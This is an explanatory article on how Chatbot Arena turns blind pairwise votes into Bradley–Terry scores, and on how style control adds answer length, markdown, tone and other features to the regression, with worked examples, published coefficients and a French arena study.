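# Controlling for Length and Markdown in Pairwise Chatbot Rankings

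## How blind votes become a chatbot ranking, and where style enters

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed language models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site's operators fit a statistical model to the votes to give each chatbot a score, and they publish the scores as a leaderboard. Developers of language models cite the leaderboard widely, so it matters what the votes measure. Voters react to the whole answer, including its length and layout, which they see before they have checked whether it is right.

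LMSYS, a research collective, opened the site in April 2023 as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site under the name LMArena to give it more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the founders announced a company, also called LMArena (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company later shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM" (for "language model"). Most of the research on style calls the platform Chatbot Arena, so LMArena and Arena are best read as names of the company.

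### From prompt to vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how each comparison on the site, called a battle, works. The site suggests no prompts, so voters ask whatever they like. It draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The voter can choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". A voter who can't decide can keep chatting with the same two models until one seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws new ones for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains.

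Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers rather than score them because they saw no way to get so many different people to follow one grading scheme. The drawback is that nobody tells voters what to reward. One person may check the arithmetic in both answers while another glances at them and picks the one that looks more thorough, and the two votes count the same. By January 2024 the site had collected around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes must have been based on a single exchange. Answers averaged 269 tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.

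According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Votes in the site's "Side by Side" mode, where users pick two named models, are also excluded. People who know that one answer comes from a famous company, or from the chatbot they pay for, may vote for the name rather than the answer. A model can also reveal its identity during the conversation, for instance by mentioning who built it. Chiang and colleagues therefore used a keyword filter to discard conversations that contained a model name such as GPT or Claude, or a company name such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though such a filter misses any clue that isn't on its word list.

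### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would come out too high. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opposition into account. It is a logistic regression that gives each model one strength number, the model coefficient, and predicts the outcome of a battle from the difference between two such numbers. On the scale of the published scores, the formula is:

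P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win about 1/1.56, or 64%, of its battles with B. The regression uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because effects add up on that scale. The table gives a few rating gaps in both points and log-odds.

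| Gap in score | Gap in log-odds (natural logarithm) | Expected win rate of the higher model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0.06 | 51% |
| 50 points | 0.29 | 57% |
| 100 points | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 points | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 points | 2.30 | 91% |

To fit the model, an analyst writes one row per battle and one column per chatbot. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give each row a 1 for the chatbot on the left, a −1 for the chatbot on the right and zeros everywhere else. They code the outcome as 1 if the left-hand chatbot won and 0 if it lost. The computer then finds the coefficients, or scores, that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

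Suppose A wins 64% of its battles against B, and B wins 64% against C. Each win rate corresponds to a gap of 100 points, so A should score 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time. If voters prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the regression finds the scores that best fit the votes overall. A single score per model can't show whether A does well against B for one reason and badly against C for another.

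Anyone who fits the model themselves needs to check which base their logarithms use. In a post on extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, Arena describes the final rescaling as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, and treats it as cosmetic. That recipe turns a 64% win rate into 100 points only if the coefficients are base-10 log-odds, as they were in the platform's early rating code, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy. Most statistical software uses natural logarithms, so its coefficients need to be multiplied by 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* works through this conversion. Multiplying natural-log coefficients by 400 keeps the models in the same order but makes every gap between them, and any shift attributed to style, 2.3 times too large.

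The 400-point scale comes from Elo ratings, the chess system that the platform used at first. Elo updates both players' ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more than old ones, which suits players who improve. In its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update, LMSYS explained that it was switching to Bradley–Terry because it had the complete record of battles and a released language model mostly stays the same, so the order of the battles should not matter. The new calculation counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because it assumes that models do not change, LMSYS began to treat dated versions of commercial models as separate competitors. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 49 points higher than the June version. A score also depends on the people who vote, so LMSYS could not say at first whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the voters and their prompts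 had changed in the meantime.

The site draws some models more often than others, so the regression weights each battle in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. By a rough calculation, 1,000 votes against opponents of equal and known strength, without ties, give a 95% confidence interval of about 21 points on either side of the score. Differences of a few points between neighbours therefore mean little unless both models have far more votes than the minimum. For this reason Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each model, which is the best and worst place that the confidence intervals allow. It labels the place itself "raw rank", which refers only to the order of the scores and does not mean that they lack a correction for style.

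### What a hidden name leaves visible

The plain regression uses only which two models were compared and which one won. It has no variables describing the answers, so whatever influenced the voter ends up in the model coefficients.

Voters may respond to both an answer's substance and its style. Substance is the content, including whether the facts are correct, the code runs, and the reply deals with the question. Style is how the answer presents that content. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented models. Model A is strong on code and facts but gives terse replies. Model B is weaker on correctness but writes long, detailed, flowery answers with attractive formatting. Either could rank first on a leaderboard built on votes. Li and colleagues wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low when users' anecdotes suggested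 otherwise.

Voters who don't know which models they are comparing can still see which answer is longer before reading either. The extra text may be padding or an explanation that the shorter answer left out, and a casual visitor may not make the effort to tell which.

Formatting stays visible too. Chatbots format their answers in markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark layout. Number signs at the start of a line make a header, double asterisks make bold type, and hyphens or numerals make a list. Without markdown, an answer might read, "To reset the router, unplug it, wait thirty seconds and plug it back in." With markdown, the same advice might appear as three numbered steps under a large header, "Resetting the router", with "thirty seconds" in bold. Both versions contain the same information, but the second looks as if more work went into it.

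The third thing is wording. A model may often open replies or refuse requests in the same way, or overuse certain phrases. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, suspected that tone and emoji might influence voters as much as layout does. Wording can also be an identity cue, which is anything in an answer that lets a reader or a program tell which model, or which company's model, wrote it. Length and layout can be identity cues too, if a model is consistent enough in them. The site shows the models' names after every vote, so frequent visitors can learn to match names to habits. Some of them may then recognise a model before they vote, and the keyword filter would not catch this, since a recognisable phrase need not contain a name.

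Suppose two models are equal in substance, but one always answers in headers and lists and wins 64% of their battles for that reason alone. The regression will put it 100 points ahead. That gap predicts votes correctly, but it is wrong as a measure of which model gives better information, and collecting more votes will only tighten the confidence interval around it. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but this does little to resolve the problem, because experts and crowd would also agree if they shared a taste for long, tidy answers.

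### Correcting after the vote or before it

One remedy, called style control, uses the existing votes but changes the calculation. An analyst measures the style of the two answers in each battle, adds the measurements to the regression as extra columns, and ranks the models by their own coefficients alone. Anyone can repeat this on published data, because LMArena has released the code behind its leaderboards as a package called Arena-Rank, which handles both the plain Bradley–Terry model and the version with style features. However, the voters saw the answers with their original length and formatting, so the analyst has to estimate afterwards how much style affected the votes.

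The other remedy, common-style rewriting, changes what the voter sees. A language model or a simpler program rewrites both answers in the same format and tone before a person or an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a person) compares them. Old votes can't be reused because they were cast on the original texts. The rewriter may also change the answers' content.

Style control and rewriting could each be useful even if they correct for only part of the effect of style and identity cues. It is still unclear whether either method removes those cues completely. Style control can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure, and a rewritten answer may still contain habits that the rewriter failed to change.

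## Adding length and markdown to the ranking regression

Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024 by adding four columns to the regression, for the differences between the two answers in the number of tokens, headers, bold spans and list items. The copy of their post on the project's old LMSYS blog, *Does style matter?*, also includes the coefficients. Arena still cites the ease of adding such columns as one of its reasons for using the Bradley–Terry model.

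### Measuring the two answers

For every battle, the analyst counts the tokens, headers, bold spans and list items in the left-hand and right-hand answers separately. These counts are easy to get slightly wrong. AI companies split text into tokens in different ways, so the analyst has to use the same tokenizer (the program that splits the text) on both answers. A comment in Python code starts with a number sign, just as a markdown header does, so a simple counter will find dozens of headers in a programming answer unless it skips the code. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, avoids most such errors by using a program to identify the document's structure before counting its markdown elements.

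The next step turns each pair of counts into a ratio:

(A − B) / (A + B)

A is the count for the left-hand answer and B the count for the right-hand one. The ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the left-hand answer has the higher count. Li and colleagues divide by the sum because the same difference can be trivial or large depending on the size of the counts. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens look equally long and give a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens look very different and give 0.33. The table shows the calculation for one invented battle.

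| Style feature | Left-hand answer | Right-hand answer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 600 | 300 | 0.33 |
| Headers | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Bold spans | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| List items | 8 | 2 | 0.60 |

The ratio works less well for headers. When only one answer has headers, the result is always 1 or −1, so one header counts as much as twenty. When neither answer has any, the formula divides zero by zero. This must happen often, since a short chat reply rarely needs a header, yet the 2024 post gives no rule for it. Setting the feature to 0 makes sense because the two answers don't differ. Another option is to add one to the denominator, which gives 0 for two answers without headers, 0.5 for one header against none and 0.95 for twenty against none. This change barely affects the length feature, where the counts run into the hundreds. Dropping battles in which neither answer has headers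 would be a mistake, because the remaining votes would come mostly from prompts that invite heavy formatting.

The analyst then standardises each ratio by subtracting its mean over all battles and dividing by its standard deviation. Each style coefficient gives the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation, so the coefficients for length and headers are on a comparable scale. If the site assigns sides at random, the mean will be close to 0 and subtracting it changes almost nothing. If the mean is not close to 0, subtracting it tilts every prediction slightly towards one side of the screen, which the analyst can avoid by only dividing by the standard deviation.

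A separate column can test whether voters favour the answer on one side. Scale AI includes a constant term for this kind of effect. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a similar fix from May 2026, when votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats turned out to favour the answer on the left.

The ratio is not the only way to express a difference in length. Li and colleagues mention the one used in the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with an LLM judge:

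tanh( (A − B) / standard deviation of (A − B) )

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the standard deviation is 300 tokens. The tanh formula then gives 0.76 for answers of 600 and 300 tokens, and also for answers of 2,300 and 2,000 tokens, because it compares lengths by the number of extra tokens. The ratio (A − B)/(A + B) compares them by proportion, so it gives 0.33 for the first pair and only 0.07 for the second. The two formulas are closely related, because the ratio equals the tanh of half the natural logarithm of A/B.

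Scale AI uses the plain difference in token counts, so 2,000 extra tokens count ten times as much as 200. In its data, left-hand answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw win rates mix the effect of length with the strength of the models that write long answers, so they can't be used as style coefficients. An analyst can choose the formula for a dataset by checking which one better predicts votes left out of the regression.

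### Fitting the model and style coefficients together

The regression looks for the coefficients that make the smallest total error over all votes. For one battle, the error is the binary cross-entropy loss:

ℓ(p, y) = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted chance that the left-hand model wins, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. If p is 0.57, the loss is 0.56 when the left-hand model wins and 0.84 when it loses. The loss is much larger when a confident prediction is wrong.

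Let Xᵢ be the row of 1, −1 and zeros that records which models met in battle i, and let β be the list of model coefficients. The raw ranking comes from choosing β to minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ( σ(Xᵢ·β), yᵢ )

where n is the number of battles and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a probability. For the adjusted ranking, let Zᵢ be the standardised style features of the same battle and γ the list of style coefficients. The analyst now chooses β and γ together to minimise

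(1/n) Σ ℓ( σ(Xᵢ·β + Zᵢ·γ), yᵢ )

The only change to the regression is the added term Zᵢ·γ, which is the sum of each style feature multiplied by its coefficient. If model A is on the left and model B is on the right, the predicted log-odds are A's coefficient minus B's, plus this term.

Fitting both sets of coefficients at once is important. If an analyst estimated the effect of length first and the models afterwards, the length estimate would include the effect of model strength whenever strong models happened to write long answers. In the reverse order, the model coefficients would absorb the effect of length.

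After the fit, the analyst multiplies the model coefficients by about 174 and adds 1,000 to put them on the usual scale. Because these scores leave out the style coefficients, a 100-point gap means the higher-scoring model should win 64% of battles in which both answers have the same length and amount of markdown. To predict real battles on the site, where the answers do differ in style, the analyst must add the style term back.

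A model's raw and adjusted scores need careful comparison because only differences between scores are meaningful. Scale AI fixes the scale by setting one model, Llama 4 Maverick, to 1,000 points. If a model used as an anchor in this way writes unusually long answers, the correction should lower it relative to the other models. But its score is fixed, so every other model appears to gain. Comparing each model's score with the average of all models in the same ranking avoids this problem.

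### Ties, penalties and weights

Because a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, its y in the loss formula is 0.5, which some software can't accept. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, explains that LMSYS used the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, which accepts only 0 and 1 for y. LMSYS therefore duplicated every row. A decisive vote appeared twice with the same result, while a tie appeared once as a win and once as a loss. This gives the same coefficients, but the fit takes twice as long. Standard errors computed by the software from the doubled table will also be too small by a factor of about 1.4, because it treats each vote as two independent votes.

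Voters can also choose "both are bad". Clayton's code first sets every outcome to 0.5 and then overwrites the decisive votes, so "both are bad" counts as a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, another version of the data with 128,287 comparisons, codes both a loss and a "both are bad" vote as 0. Using that column in a Bradley–Terry regression would count every "both are bad" vote as a win for the right-hand model.

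The regression usually also needs a small penalty. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add a term λ‖θ‖ to the loss, where θ contains all the coefficients, ‖θ‖ measures their overall size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the solution is not unique, because the votes determine only the differences between model coefficients. With the usual penalty based on squared coefficients, the model coefficients average zero. The penalty also keeps a new model's score finite if the model has won all its battles so far.

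A heavy penalty shrinks the style coefficients too, which leaves part of the effect of style in the model scores. The strength of a given λ also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over battles. Angelopoulos and colleagues sum it, while the formulas above average it. With a million battles, the same λ is a million times stronger relative to the average than to the sum.

Finally, the regression multiplies each battle's loss by a weight that corrects for uneven sampling. If one pair of models has met 10,000 times and another 500 times, each battle of the second pair counts twenty times as much. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it uses. The platform improved its weighting scheme in July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

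The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people vote. If the model were exact, a fit without weights would settle on the same scores given enough votes. When no set of scores can reproduce every win rate, the weights determine which pairs the regression fits most closely. They also affect the style coefficients. Voters may reward length more in some match-ups than in others, and the single length coefficient is an average that depends on how heavily each match-up is weighted.

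### Confidence intervals and the Arena-Rank package

Until July 2025 the platform computed its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new dataset of the same size from the recorded battles, with some battles repeated and others left out, and fitted the regression again. In the version Clayton describes, it did this 100 times, then used each model's median result as its score and the spread of its results as the error bar. This took more than 19 minutes on about 1.7 million battles, and Clayton reduced the time to 8 seconds.

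Much of that gain came from merging identical rows. With 138 models and three possible outcomes, the 1.7 million battles contained only about 22,000 distinct combinations, so the computer could process each combination once and multiply by its count. Style control makes merging nearly useless because almost every row becomes distinct. Two battles between the same models with the same winner seldom have exactly the same ratio of lengths.

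LMArena has since replaced the bootstrap with a formula for the confidence intervals, based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, which are estimates found by minimising an average loss. With many battles, the estimated coefficients are approximately normally distributed around their true values. Their variance can be calculated from a single fit, using how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and how much individual battles pull the coefficients in different directions. LMArena found the new intervals very close to the bootstrapped ones. It also reported that the new weights widened the intervals, so more models were tied.

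The sample output on the LMArena package page, from a fit without style features, gives gemini-2.5-pro a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the 95% interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53. The interval for grok-4-0709, which has fewer votes, runs from 1078.44 to 1108.25. Only gemini-2.5-pro's interval lies wholly above that range, so grok-4-0709 could rank as high as second. Seven of the other nine models on the printed list have intervals that reach above 1078.44, so it could also rank as low as eighth, even before counting models further down.

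Both methods of computing intervals miss some sources of error. They treat battles as independent, although one person may have cast many of the votes, and they don't allow for the analyst having chosen the wrong style features. Checking whether a model's raw and adjusted intervals overlap is also the wrong way to judge whether style control has changed its score, because both scores come from the same votes and their errors largely move together. A better test is to resample the battles, fit both versions to each sample and look at the spread of the difference between the two scores.

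Most people can run the correction without writing any of this themselves. The Arena-Rank package from LMArena handles style through an extension for "contextual features". It includes the weights and the closed-form intervals, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code. The package separates data preparation from fitting, so an analyst can prepare a table of battles once and fit several regressions to it.

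The shortest example in the documentation needs only the two models' names and the winner, so it produces a raw ranking. The adjusted ranking has its own notebook among the package's examples. Both can run on public data, since LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations from between April and July of that year. Model AI Assignments' *Ranking Large Language Models with LMArena* takes longer but lets readers build the regression by hand, in a university exercise that first fits the models and then adds length and formatting.

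### What the 2024 coefficients mean in points

LMSYS fitted the regression three times: with all four style features, with the markdown features alone and with length alone.

| Style features in the regression | Length | List items | Headers | Bold spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

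When the regression includes all four features, length has by far the largest coefficient. An advantage of one standard deviation in length goes with an increase of 0.249 in the log-odds of winning, or about 43 points. The same advantage goes with about 5 points for list items, 4 for headers and 3 for bold spans. LMSYS published no confidence intervals with these coefficients, so the order of the three markdown features may not be reliable.

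The earlier example of answers with 600 and 300 tokens again shows what the length coefficient implies for a single battle. Their ratio is 1/3. The post doesn't give the mean and standard deviation of the ratios, so this calculation assumes a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The standardised feature is then 0.333/0.3, or 1.11, and multiplying it by 0.249 gives about 0.277 log-odds. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would therefore have a 57% chance of winning. The model with the shorter answer would have to be about 48 points stronger to have an even chance.

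This figure depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. With 0.2 instead of 0.3, the advantage would be 72 points, and with 0.4 it would be 36. Converting published style coefficients into points therefore also requires the standard deviations, which will differ between datasets.

The ratio also caps the gain from length at 144 points. An answer four times as long as its rival has a ratio of 0.6 and gains about 87 points, less than double the gain for an answer twice as long.

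The markdown features add less than length does, even in a battle as lopsided as the one in the first table. If we assume that each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the extra headers, bold spans and list items together add about 0.095 log-odds, or 16 points. In total, style gives the left-hand answer an advantage of about 64 points and a 59% chance of winning.

A model's ranking depends on its average over many battles. A model whose length ratio averages 0.15 against its opponents would lose roughly 22 points from the length correction, again assuming 0.3. Corrections of this kind moved some models by several places in 2024.

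The markdown coefficients are much smaller when the regression includes length. The coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 for list items, from 0.056 to 0.019 for bold spans and from 0.044 to 0.024 for headers. This happens because longer answers tend to contain more of all three, so when the regression has no column for length, the list coefficient includes part of length's association with winning. Once length has its own column, the list coefficient reflects only what lists add between answers of similar length.

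The list coefficient drops by 0.080 when length is added, which is about a third of the length coefficient. Under a standard result for linear regression, which holds only approximately for logistic regression, this suggests that an answer one standard deviation ahead in list items was typically about a third of a standard deviation ahead in length, with the other markdown features held equal. Adding markdown lowers the length coefficient by only 7%, from 0.267 to 0.249.

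So a regression with markdown alone would have given a misleading estimate of how much voters care about lists. The length coefficient could also be misleading if length is correlated with something unmeasured that voters care about. These coefficients describe associations, so they don't show whether voters reward length itself or the extra content that comes with it.

### How the votes separate length from the model

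If one model always writes long answers and usually wins, either answer length or model strength could explain its wins. The regression can separate the two effects only because the same model's answers vary in length.

Suppose models A and B have met 2,000 times. In half of these battles A's answer was twice as long as B's, and in the other half B's was twice as long as A's. A won 57% of the first group and 43% of the second. The columns for the models are identical in all 2,000 rows, with 1 for A and −1 for B if A is always on the left, so only the length column can explain the difference between the groups. The regression combines comparisons like this across all pairs of models to estimate the length coefficient, and then applies it to the differences in typical length between models.

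Suppose every model always wrote at one fixed length. Length would then be a permanent trait of the model, like a chess player's age at a tournament. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, which documents a package for the statistical language R, treats such traits differently from effects that vary between contests. The package can use a trait to help explain why some players are stronger, and add a random error for what the trait leaves unexplained. Style control instead gives each model its own unrestricted coefficient, which can completely absorb any permanent trait.

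If each model always wrote responses of the same length, a regression using plain differences in token counts, as Scale AI does, could not separate the effect of length from model strength. The length column would be an exact linear combination of the model columns, so infinitely many sets of model and length coefficients would fit the votes equally well. With a penalty, the software would still return an answer, but the penalty rather than the votes would determine which of those sets it returned.

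The ratio leaves a little information for estimating the effect of length. If three models always write 200, 400 and 800 tokens, the ratio is 0.33 for each adjacent pair and 0.60 for the longest and shortest. If the ratios added up perfectly, the last figure would be 0.67, and the model coefficients could reproduce the length column exactly. The whole estimate would depend on the difference between 0.60 and 0.67. Any small failure of the Bradley–Terry model, such as voter preferences specific to one match-up and unrelated to length, could easily outweigh that difference.

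Real chatbots fall between these cases. They adapt response length to the prompt, but some are consistently wordier than others. An analyst can gauge the problem by regressing the length feature on the model columns and checking how much of its variation they explain. If they explain 90%, the standard error of the length coefficient will be roughly three times as large as if they explained none. The adjusted scores of unusually wordy or terse models will also become less certain, because correcting them means multiplying that uncertain coefficient by a large average difference in length.

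The regression applies the same coefficient to every model and prompt, so even a precise estimate may not suit them all. An extra 300 tokens may improve an answer about history but annoy someone who asked for a phone number. Arena had a similar problem with its leaderboard for web-search chatbots. In August 2025 it noticed that style affected those votes differently from votes in ordinary chat, and it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking that leaderboard's default again while it studied the difference.

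## Choosing which style features to control

The four columns Li and colleagues added cover length, headers, bold text and lists. Voters can also notice an answer's tone, emoji, links to sources and how long it takes to appear. If an analyst leaves out tone, for example, a model that answers every question enthusiastically keeps any advantage this brings.

Adding a column for everything a voter might notice causes two other problems. Many style features occur together, so the votes contain little information about each one's separate effect, and the coefficients change whenever the analyst adds another column. Some features also help make an answer good. For example, a column for the number of cited sources could lower the scores of models that do more research.

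### Tone and emoji

In April 2025 Chen and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone, under the name "sentiment control". Tone requires judgement and can't simply be counted like emoji, so they had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, label the chatbot's side of each conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. They instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a warm reply about a funeral could still count as positive.

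They fitted the regression once with all the style features and once with only emoji and tone.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown included | Coefficient with emoji and tone only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

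Chen and colleagues describe positive tone as having a strong effect, but the length coefficient in the same regression is 0.238. The tone coefficients also shrink when the regression includes length and markdown, so cheerful answers probably tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

Tone appears far more important in raw win rates than in the full regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of about 98 points, but their coefficients in the regression differ by only 0.054, or 9 points. If Chen and colleagues standardised the tone columns and each had a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap would be 19 points. Either way, most of the raw advantage is associated with other factors, such as the strength of the models that write cheerfully.

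The slightly negative emoji coefficient doesn't mean that voters dislike emoji. Gemini probably labels an answer full of emoji as cheerful, and if so, the tone columns already include much of the effect of emoji. Chen and colleagues published no confidence intervals, and a coefficient this small may not differ from zero.

The five tone columns are also redundant, because every answer has exactly one label and the differences between the two answers therefore always add up to zero across the columns. So only the gaps between the tone coefficients are meaningful. Leaving out the neutral column solves this, because each remaining coefficient then compares one tone with neutral.

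Tone can be part of the task as well. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for rudeness. A rude reply answers such a prompt better, but the regression treats its tone as style.

Controlling for all the style features lowered xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental relative to the raw ranking and raised Anthropic's Claude 3.7. That comparison adds ten columns at once, so some of the movement comes from length and markdown. Chen and colleagues also warn that positive tone may be correlated with answer quality.

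### Thirteen features in a French arena

The most detailed test of a longer list of style features comes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from the arena, excluding ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. Their main formatting analysis covers 137,113 battles among 116 models, each appearing in at least 100.

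Compar:IA lets people continue a conversation after voting, and people did so in 11.2% of these conversations. A count based on the finished conversation would include text the voter had not yet seen, so Zilinskas and colleagues rebuilt each answer as it stood at the time of the vote. They also removed any marked passages of hidden reasoning, which some models write before their answer.

They measured thirteen features in three families:

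- Formatting: headers, list items, bold spans, code blocks and emoji.
- Length: the number of tokens.
- Language: three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary variety, average sentence length and the share of long sentences.

The type-token ratio (TTR), the simpler measure of vocabulary variety, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids most of this problem by calculating the ratio in a 50-word window that slides through the text and averaging the results.

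Zilinskas and colleagues report each coefficient as the change in an answer's odds of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead on that feature. For two equal models, an increase of 19% raises the odds from 1 to 1.19, which is a 54% chance of winning, or a rating gap of about 30 points. They standardised the plain difference between the two answers' counts, so these figures can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' coefficients, which are based on ratios.

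| Feature | Fitted alone | Five formatting features together | All thirteen features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | – | – | +16.8% |

All these fits include the model columns. The last column uses the 127,092 battles with every measurement and caps extreme differences. On those battles, the formatting-only estimate for bold was 20.4%, so nearly all of the fall to 11.0% comes from adding length and language.

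When features are fitted separately, several can get credit for the same votes. Adding up the five separate estimates in the first column suggests an advantage of about 126 points for an answer one standard deviation ahead in every kind of formatting. Fitting the five together gives about 64. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether pairs of formatting features, such as bold text under headers, had a special effect in combination. None of the ten pairs did after they corrected for multiple tests.

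### Reading coefficients that overlap

The 8.3% coefficient for length, about 14 points, is small compared with the results from Chatbot Arena, but it does not show that French voters care little about length. The thirteen features include TTR, which falls in longer answers and has a coefficient of −26.3%, so part of the association between length and winning appears under TTR. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to formatting alone, it had the largest coefficient, but that coefficient shrank substantially after they added the language features.

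TTR also complicates the result for MATTR. The 16.8% is for an answer that is ahead in MATTR but level in TTR. At any given length, an answer with more varied vocabulary will usually score higher on both measures, and because their coefficients have opposite signs, its total advantage should be smaller. Repeating the regression without TTR would show how much smaller.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that the associations for bold text and MATTR, a measure of vocabulary variety, changed least across their checks. MATTR was almost unrelated to overall length. Replacing it with another measure of vocabulary variety gave a coefficient of 12.7%, and recalculating MATTR without common function words gave 11.7%. However, MATTR's coefficient was only 4.5% among shorter answers, compared with 16.5% among longer ones. The coefficient for length fell from 44.6% among shorter answers to 6.3% among longer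 ones.

Correcting for vocabulary variety, as measured by MATTR, could penalise a model for being specific, because an answer that uses precise technical terms will have more varied vocabulary than one that repeats generalities.

The other language features added little. Average sentence length seemed important, at 23.7%, when the regression had no columns for the models, but adding those columns reduced the figure to 2.3%. Models that write longer sentences evidently win more often for other reasons.

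The effect of formatting also varied between groups of votes. In a regression with formatting features only, bold had a coefficient of 30.1% when people voted after one message and 7.4% when they voted after several. The coefficient for MATTR barely changed between the two groups. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure helps most when voters know little else about the models. However, people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Lists had a coefficient of 13.8% in battles between lower-rated models and −5.4% in battles between top-rated models.

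Bold had a positive coefficient in all fourteen subjects tested, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The type of task mattered more for some other features. Code blocks had a coefficient of 0.8% overall, but 13.1% for coding prompts and −6.1% for writing prompts. These task results are tentative, because untested keyword rules sorted the prompts and put about a third of them under "other".

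### Whether the longer list improves the ranking

The choice of features had a large effect on individual models' ranks. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral's mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for all thirteen features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places instead of 18, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 instead of 19.

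These large moves came with only a small improvement in fit. The formatting regression identified the winner in 63.5% of the battles. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and the language features raised it to 64.2%. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated these figures on the same votes they used to fit the coefficients, so the improvement on new votes might be even smaller.

They then compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, supplied the benchmark scores, including its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two lists order the same models. A value of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

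| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All thirteen controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
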